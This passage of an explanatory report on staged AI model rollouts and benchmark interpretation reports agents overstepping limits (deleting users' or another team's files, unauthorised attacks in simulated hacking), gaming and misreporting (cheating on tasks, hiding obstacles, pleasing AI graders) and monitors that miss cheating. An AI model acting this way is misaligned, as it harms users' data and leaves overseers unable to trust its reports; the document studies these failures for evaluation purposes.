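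Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" before the wide release on 9 July, after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Axios reported no details of the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they affected the model, its safeguards or only the release plan.

The partners used GPT-5.6 through the API and Codex, so they had no chance to find the problems that users soon reported in ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched with the wide release. Partners who used Codex could have encountered the deletion fault, but government-approved companies are probably stricter about permissions than individual Mac users.

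The restriction may also have shut out useful testers. Theo Browne, who praised the model at its release, mentioned a period when "we lost access to 5.6". If the government's limit was the reason, OpenAI lost a heavy user's reports because of a precaution against misuse.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "messy" rollout

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for cybersecurity customers. Its announcement gave no explicit reason for this order. Limiting misuse is a plausible reason, since the model had reached the Critical level for hacking and the company said it was being "especially careful". But a delay of about two days would have added little protection, because the version released that day already refused advanced security work, such as writing a program to prove that a weakness can be exploited.

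A shortage of computing capacity could also explain the delay, though OpenAI has not confirmed one. Altman planned to begin the wider rollout with Pro subscribers, according to *OpenAI Launched GPT-6 Astra to Headlines, Not to Paying Users* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog that documents problems with AI. Starting with subscribers to an expensive plan makes sense for a company that is short of chips, but it makes less sense as a search for flaws, because people on cheaper plans would have different problems.

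Altman apologised for a "messy rollout" within hours of the launch, The Verge reported in *Sam Altman apologizes for ‘messy’ GPT-6 Astra rollout*. OpenAI then reset subscribers' usage limits once for each day they waited. This change compensated people for the staged rollout itself. The two-day stage left hardly any time to find a fault in the model, let alone fix one.

The AI Downside accepted that staged rollouts are defensible but objected that "launch" now often means an announcement, with the product to follow. Announcing early also makes a stage less useful as a test, because once a company has announced its best model, every extra day of testing annoys paying customers and stopping the rollout becomes embarrassing. The blog also noted that Astra had no European data zone at launch. Businesses that must keep their data in Europe were therefore missing from every stage, so the rollout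 could not reveal problems that only they would have found.

### Gemini 4 Carbon starts with defenders

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and gave it first to selected security teams, with more to follow through Fairwind, which has over 650 partners. *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google promised a wide release "as soon as possible", once it had gathered feedback and adjusted the model's guardrails. KIberblick added that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models. The limited release was therefore mainly a precaution against misuse, with some testing of the safeguards. Neither account gave limited capacity or a search for everyday flaws as a reason for it.

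Google's evidence about Carbon's ordinary behaviour came from inside the company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that serious misalignment alerts in Google's internal coding environments fell by almost 80%, and that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon. KIberblick objected that outsiders could not check such findings while so few people had the model.

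Independent evaluators tested Carbon during the limited stage, and their results were less favorable. Franzen reported that Carbon hallucinated more often than Argon on a test of factual knowledge. This doesn't necessarily contradict Google's figure, because a model can support more of its claims while working and still guess more often when asked about an obscure fact. But it shows why a company should include independent evaluators in a stage otherwise reserved for security teams.

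*Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model's release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November. The reports by Franzen and KIberblick predate this release, so they cannot show whether the defenders' feedback changed the guardrails. Thirteen days is long enough to adjust a filter, but probably too short to retrain a frontier model and test it again. If the defenders had found a lasting flaw, Google would have had to delay the release or accept the flaw. Google released its next model, Neon, eight days after Carbon.

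All three stages ended in a wider release. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, but it acted on its own alignment tests.

### A trial that could find rough edges

A laboratory that wanted to catch confusing summaries or abandoned jobs could run a trial before announcing the model, when stopping would be less embarrassing. For a coding agent, it might work like this:

1. The company asks for volunteers and tells them that they may get either the new model or the old one. It then assigns each account at random.
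2. Both groups use the same instructions, tools, effort setting and limits.
3. For the first week, 500 accounts in each group use the agent in a sandbox.
4. If the results allow it, 10,000 accounts in each group use it for four more weeks.
5. The company then moves a random 5% of all its users to the new model, with a button for going back, before it releases the model to everyone.

Each account is assigned to one model because people can't judge a model that changes halfway through a job. The old model has to stay in the trial to the end so that problems unrelated to the new model, such as a server failure in the second week, affect both groups and the comparison remains fair. A company that instead compared this month's complaints with last month's might blame the new model for the server failure. The last step draws on all users because volunteers differ from the public.

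The company also needs measures suited to each flaw. After a job, it could ask some users which files the agent had changed and compare their answers with the record. It could count jobs that users restart or undo within a day, and look for loops in which the agent repeats the same command. To find obstacles the agent didn't report, it could search the records for jobs with a missing file and check what the agent told the user.

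Written stopping rules say in advance which results will end or delay the trial. The thresholds here are only examples.

| What the company watches | Rule |
|---|---|
| Attempts to delete files outside the task | One confirmed attempt pauses the trial until engineers explain it |
| Unreported obstacles | Expand only with good evidence that the rate is less than 3 points above the old model's |
| Users' answers about what changed | Expand only with good evidence that the share of right answers is less than 3 points lower |
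| Return to the old model | Pause if more than 10% of users go back within two weeks |

The rules on obstacles and users' answers require the company to show that the new model is nearly as good as the old one before expanding access. If the company could expand whenever it found no significant difference, it would have an incentive to run a tiny trial, because tiny trials rarely find one. Showing that a model is nearly as good takes more data. With an old rate of 11%, the company would need about 1,700 tasks with obstacles in each group to have an 80% chance of approving a new model that was exactly as good as the old one. If one job in ten has an obstacle, that means about 17,000 jobs in each group.

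The rules should also fix the dates on which the company will check the results. If it checks one measure ten times at the 5% level and stops at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. A team eager to launch could make the opposite mistake and keep checking until the results looked good. Statisticians can allow for repeated checks by setting a stricter threshold for each one. Someone who is not responsible for the launch date should apply the rules, and the trial should stay at its current size until that person approves the next step.

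Engineers need to test the rollback before the trial begins. They could move a few hundred accounts to the new model and back, then check that old conversations, saved notes and half-finished jobs still work. They also need enough servers to run the old model for everyone who might return to it.

Rolling back a release doesn't restore deleted files, so the trial starts in a sandbox. But an ordinary sandbox would also have hidden the fault that destroyed Shumer's files. To detect such a fault, engineers could give the agent a disposable copy of the user's files and record every deletion it attempts there. They could then count how often the fault occurs without anyone losing data.

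The first five weeks of this trial would take up half of the roughly ten weeks between one company's flagship releases in autumn 2026. People in the comparison group would wait longer for a better model, and rivals might release their models first. The company could save time by starting the trial while its last safety tests were still running, provided the model had already passed the tests for serious danger.

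Staged access can help a company estimate how long a flaw is likely to last. If users of the new model have less trouble each week although nobody has changed the model or the software, they are probably adapting to it. If the flaw is confusing summaries, for example, the company could also change an instruction for a random half of these users. If the summaries become clear for that half only, it can use the new instruction for everyone and release the model. If they stay confusing after four weeks of practice and several changes of instruction, the fault is probably in the trained model, and the company would learn this while most of its customers were still using the old one.

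## What public evaluation adds to separating lasting from transient flaws

Only a laboratory can run a trial like that on an unreleased model, and it does not have to publish the results. After release, anyone with access can test the model, but launch-week posts usually describe one attempt at one task, with settings that readers don't know. A good outside evaluator gives several models the same tasks under the same procedure, repeats the runs, and publishes enough for others to check the results.

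ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, meets most of this standard. It publishes its testing software and, for ARC-AGI-3, replays of the moves each model made. It keeps some puzzles private and bars companies from retaining any it sends to their servers. Some of its donors are AI laboratories, so staff with a personal interest in a laboratory must stay out of decisions about testing that laboratory's models.

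However, ARC Prize runs each test only once, probably because of the cost. Its 12 published results for GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 at list prices, so running each test five times would have cost about $1.8 million.

Companies' own launch figures can be harder to check. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found five altered metrics. The model's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers objected that the system card did not say how many questions the hallucination test had. A rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about 1.2 points with 1,000 questions and 3.9 points with 100, so a fall to 2% would be hard to explain by chance in the larger test but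 not in the smaller one.

### How an index can hide a decline

An index can hide losses on some benchmarks behind gains on others. GPT-6 Astra only matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to TNW, Astra's hallucination rate on one of the company's tests fell from 92% to 51%, but it became worse at banking support, scientific programming in Python and reasoning over long inputs. A bank that found its support assistant less useful after the upgrade could have supported its complaint with the separate results, but not with the index.

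Artificial Analysis also changes the index. Version 4.2 soon added harder tasks and more private test sets to prevent gaming, and by November OpenAI was citing version 5.0.1. So GPT-6 Astra's 61 in September and GPT-6.2 Astra's 62 in November do not show a one-point improvement. The effort setting can also change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led the November index at maximum effort, but Mowshowitz noted that it tied with its rivals at 62 at a more reasonable setting.

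### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by comparing the number of actions it needs in each puzzle game with a human baseline. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one.

The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. A model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but the harness does not preserve its private reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on this harness is therefore comparable with Fable 5.2's 81.2% and Gemini 4 Argon's 49.8%. The adapted harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models, such as keeping their reasoning between requests. The 100% measures what a developer can get from GPT-6.2 Astra with those features, and does not show that it is better at the games than Fable 5.2.

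OpenAI argued for the adapted approach in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

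The Decoder reported that ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without companies' own settings keeps comparisons fair. But a standard set-up is not necessarily neutral, and part of the dispute was over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked useful features. The adapted score is probably more useful to someone who uses GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, because Codex also keeps reasoning and condenses history. Developers whose software treats every company's model alike would learn more from the standard score.

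Comparing the two scores helps separate transient flaws from lasting ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra keeps forgetting its plan in an app that discards its reasoning, the 30-point gap suggests that changing the app would help. Claude Code's forgetfulness in spring 2026 had a similar cause.

The harness can also alter the apparent effect of other settings, as the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* show.

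| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort makes almost no difference to GPT-6 Astra's performance with the adapted harness, but someone who tested only the standard harness would conclude that the model needs maximum effort. Oddly, the model also did twice as well on the standard harness with no reasoning as with low effort. One run at each setting is not enough to tell whether that was chance.

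Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. After GPT-6 Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% on the adapted harness with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. TNW admitted doing this in its own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

### Anonymous votes and the Llama 4 episode

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena, uses visitors' votes to measure whether people like a model's replies, which benchmarks with right answers don't measure. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks the more helpful answer. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should win about 64% of their contests.

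Hiding the models' names removes the effect of hype, which probably influenced reactions to GPT-5. But people vote soon after reading the answers, so their votes are unlikely to reveal that a model loses track of its task after three hours. Voters may also reward flattery, as ChatGPT users did with the thumbs-up button in 2025. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies can tune a model to the formats and subjects popular on the voting site.

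A leaderboard score can also belong to a different version of a model from the one the public gets. When Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 for the version called Maverick, which put it second on the LMArena leaderboard. The score belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the release, later said that the company had fudged the results.

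Users also complained that Llama 4's quality varied between services. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, replied that it would take several days to get all the public versions working properly. He was in effect describing a transient flaw. The leaderboard score couldn't be used to check his explanation because it came from a different model.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that the problem went beyond one release. Chatbot Arena let a few companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. In their simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that a company could get a higher score even by submitting identical models.

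A company can get a higher score by submitting identical copies of a model and publishing only the best result, because each score includes some luck. Suppose it submits ten copies, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 20 points. The highest score will be about 31 points too high on average.

After the Llama 4 episode, LMArena published more than 2,000 of its head-to-head contests and said it was updating its policies to make evaluations fair and reproducible. It disputed parts of *The Leaderboard Illusion* and defended letting companies test models before release. Anyone who uses a leaderboard to judge a complaint should still check that the complaint is about the version that was ranked.

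### Why good measures disagree about GPT-6.2 Astra

In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. It cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra also led the alignment part of GDPx. Yet early testers disliked it, partly because it got stuck in loops and abandoned jobs. These findings can all be true because they concern different behaviour.

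Gray Swan's test covers shortcuts that fool the scoring system, defeat the purpose of the task or cross a boundary, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). It uses 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. An agent that repeats steps without making progress, or gives up and admits it, takes no such shortcut. Giving up early may even lower an agent's cheating rate because it leaves less time to cheat.

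| Measure | Behaviour covered | Result for GPT-6.2 Astra | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's cheating test | Dishonest shortcuts and crossed boundaries | 0.8%, the lowest rate | A job the agent abandons |
| GDPx alignment | Asking permission and protecting personal data, among others | 37.6%, the highest score | A confusing summary |
| OpenAI's Blocker Deception test | Reporting an obstacle that stopped the work | 22.28% unreported on coding tasks, twice its predecessor's rate | A loop |
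| Early testers' reports | Whether the model is useful and pleasant in their own work | Mostly negative | How often a fault occurs |

The averages also hide differences between scenarios. Gray Swan averages its results over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in only one of them would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of that scenario's runs and 4.0% if it cheated in all of them. Fable 5.2 scored 4.1%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), so most of its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra could come from a single scenario. A developer choosing between the models should first find out which scenarios each one cheated in.

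If Mowshowitz is right that the model is good at pleasing AI graders, that skill could also explain some of its good scores. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so companies can't easily train on them, but that would not stop a model that had learned to please graders in general. Automated monitors can also miss cheating, so the UK AI Security Institute treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. The US standards agency NIST similarly describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about a model.

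Tests of similar behaviour can give opposite results. In OpenAI's test with very hard or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra overstepped less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in simulated hacking exercises, with the filters that normally block such attacks turned off. Astra may have improved in situations like OpenAI's test but not in those like AISI's, so OpenAI's result alone is not enough to show that overstepping is fixed.

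Collections of user reports can help evaluators decide what else to test. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. It labelled 43.4% of them as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 6.0% as reward hacking. Nobody has verified the reports, and readers can't calculate how often agents misbehave without knowing how many jobs went well. But the reports suggest that a model could stop reward hacking and still cause many of the other problems users describe.

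### How to classify a reported flaw

A public score seldom measures the exact problem someone has complained about. A user or an outside tester can investigate that problem directly by changing one possible cause at a time.

1. Save the exact prompt, any attached files, the date, the effort setting and the version of the app. Decide what will count as a failure before running it again.
2. Repeat the prompt in new conversations, with memory turned off. Fifty runs are enough to reveal a large difference between two set-ups, but small differences need far more.
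3. Run the same prompt in the app and on the dated snapshot through the API, with the same effort setting.
4. Change the effort, the instructions and the harness, one at a time. Try a clearer version of the prompt as well, in case the user's habits are the cause.
5. Repeat the test after a week and after any repair the company announces. Run the snapshot on the same days as a check.
6. Test the previous model, and the next one when it comes out.

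If possible, someone who doesn't know which set-up produced a reply should decide whether it failed. An agent should work only on disposable copies of files.

Suppose a shop owner asks a new model to sort 60 customer reviews into a table by topic. The model sorts only 41 but reports that it has finished. A tester counts any table with missing reviews as a failure and runs the saved prompt 50 times in each set-up. These results are invented.

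| Set-up | Failures in 50 runs |
|---|---|
| App, first week | 21 (42%) |
| Snapshot through the API | 6 (12%) |
| Snapshot at higher effort | 5 (10%) |
| Snapshot with an instruction to be brief | 19 (38%) |
| App, a week later | 22 (44%) |
| App, after the company removes an instruction to be brief | 7 (14%) |
| Snapshot, on the day of that repair | 6 (12%) |
| Previous model's snapshot | 1 (2%) |
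| Next model's snapshot | 1 (2%) |

The app fails 30 percentage points more often than the snapshot, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 46 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and something in the app is probably making the model worse. The tester notices that the app's replies are shorter and adds an instruction to the API requests asking for brief replies. The snapshot's failure rate rises to 38%, close to the app's. A week later the app is no better, which makes a brief server fault unlikely. When the company removes its own instruction, the app's failure rate falls to 14% while the snapshot's stays at 12%.

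The remaining failures are harder to classify. The new model failed six times and the previous one once, but if the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 11% of the time. The tester therefore runs each snapshot another 200 times. The new model fails 25 times, compared with four for the previous model and five for the next, which is strong evidence that the new model is worse than both at this task.

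The shop owner had found two flaws. A transient flaw in the app's instruction caused about 30 of the original 42 percentage points, and a lasting flaw in the trained model caused the other 12. Until the next model arrives, the owner can count the rows or send the reviews in smaller batches.

The most useful patterns are these:

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Common in the app, rare on the snapshot | The app's instructions, tools or choice of model | Transient |
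| Appears in the app and API, then stops within days | A serving fault or overloaded servers | Transient |
| Depends on one effort setting or harness | That setting or harness | Usually transient |
| Disappears when the user writes a clearer prompt | Habits that suited an earlier model | Usually transient |
| Persists on the snapshot in every set-up, but is rare in the previous model | The new model's training | Lasting |
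| Persists in the previous, current and next models | A shared weakness, or a faulty test | Lasting if the test is sound |

### Where the procedure fails

Some companies may offer no dated snapshot of a model, or may retire it before testing ends. A tester can then compare the app from week to week but can't tell whether the company changed the model or the software around it. Running an older model on the same days helps a little, because if both get worse on the same afternoon, the servers are a more likely cause than training. Even with a snapshot, the serving software can change, as happened with Claude in 2025.

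Long tasks make repetition slow and expensive. Theo Browne's attempt to have GPT-6.2 Astra rewrite TypeScript ran for seven days, so 50 runs in sequence would take almost a year. At the average costs per task that Artificial Analysis reported, the 1,050 runs in the invented test would cost about $4,200 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $27,900 with Fable 5.2. A tester can save money by keeping a copy of the job from just before it went wrong and repeating only the last hour. This works for a sudden mistake, but it can hide a flaw that develops over several days, because every run starts with the same damaged history.

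Most users can't test for rare faults, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder. Some complaints also depend on months of conversation and saved memories, which a new conversation doesn't contain and the user may not want to share. Other complaints are about warmth or clarity. Testing these requires several people to compare replies without knowing which model wrote them, and those people may disagree.

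Instructions can also make a lasting flaw look transient. Someone who tested GPT-6.2 Astra only in Codex, before and after OpenAI added its instructions about reporting obstacles, might wrongly conclude that the flaw was gone.
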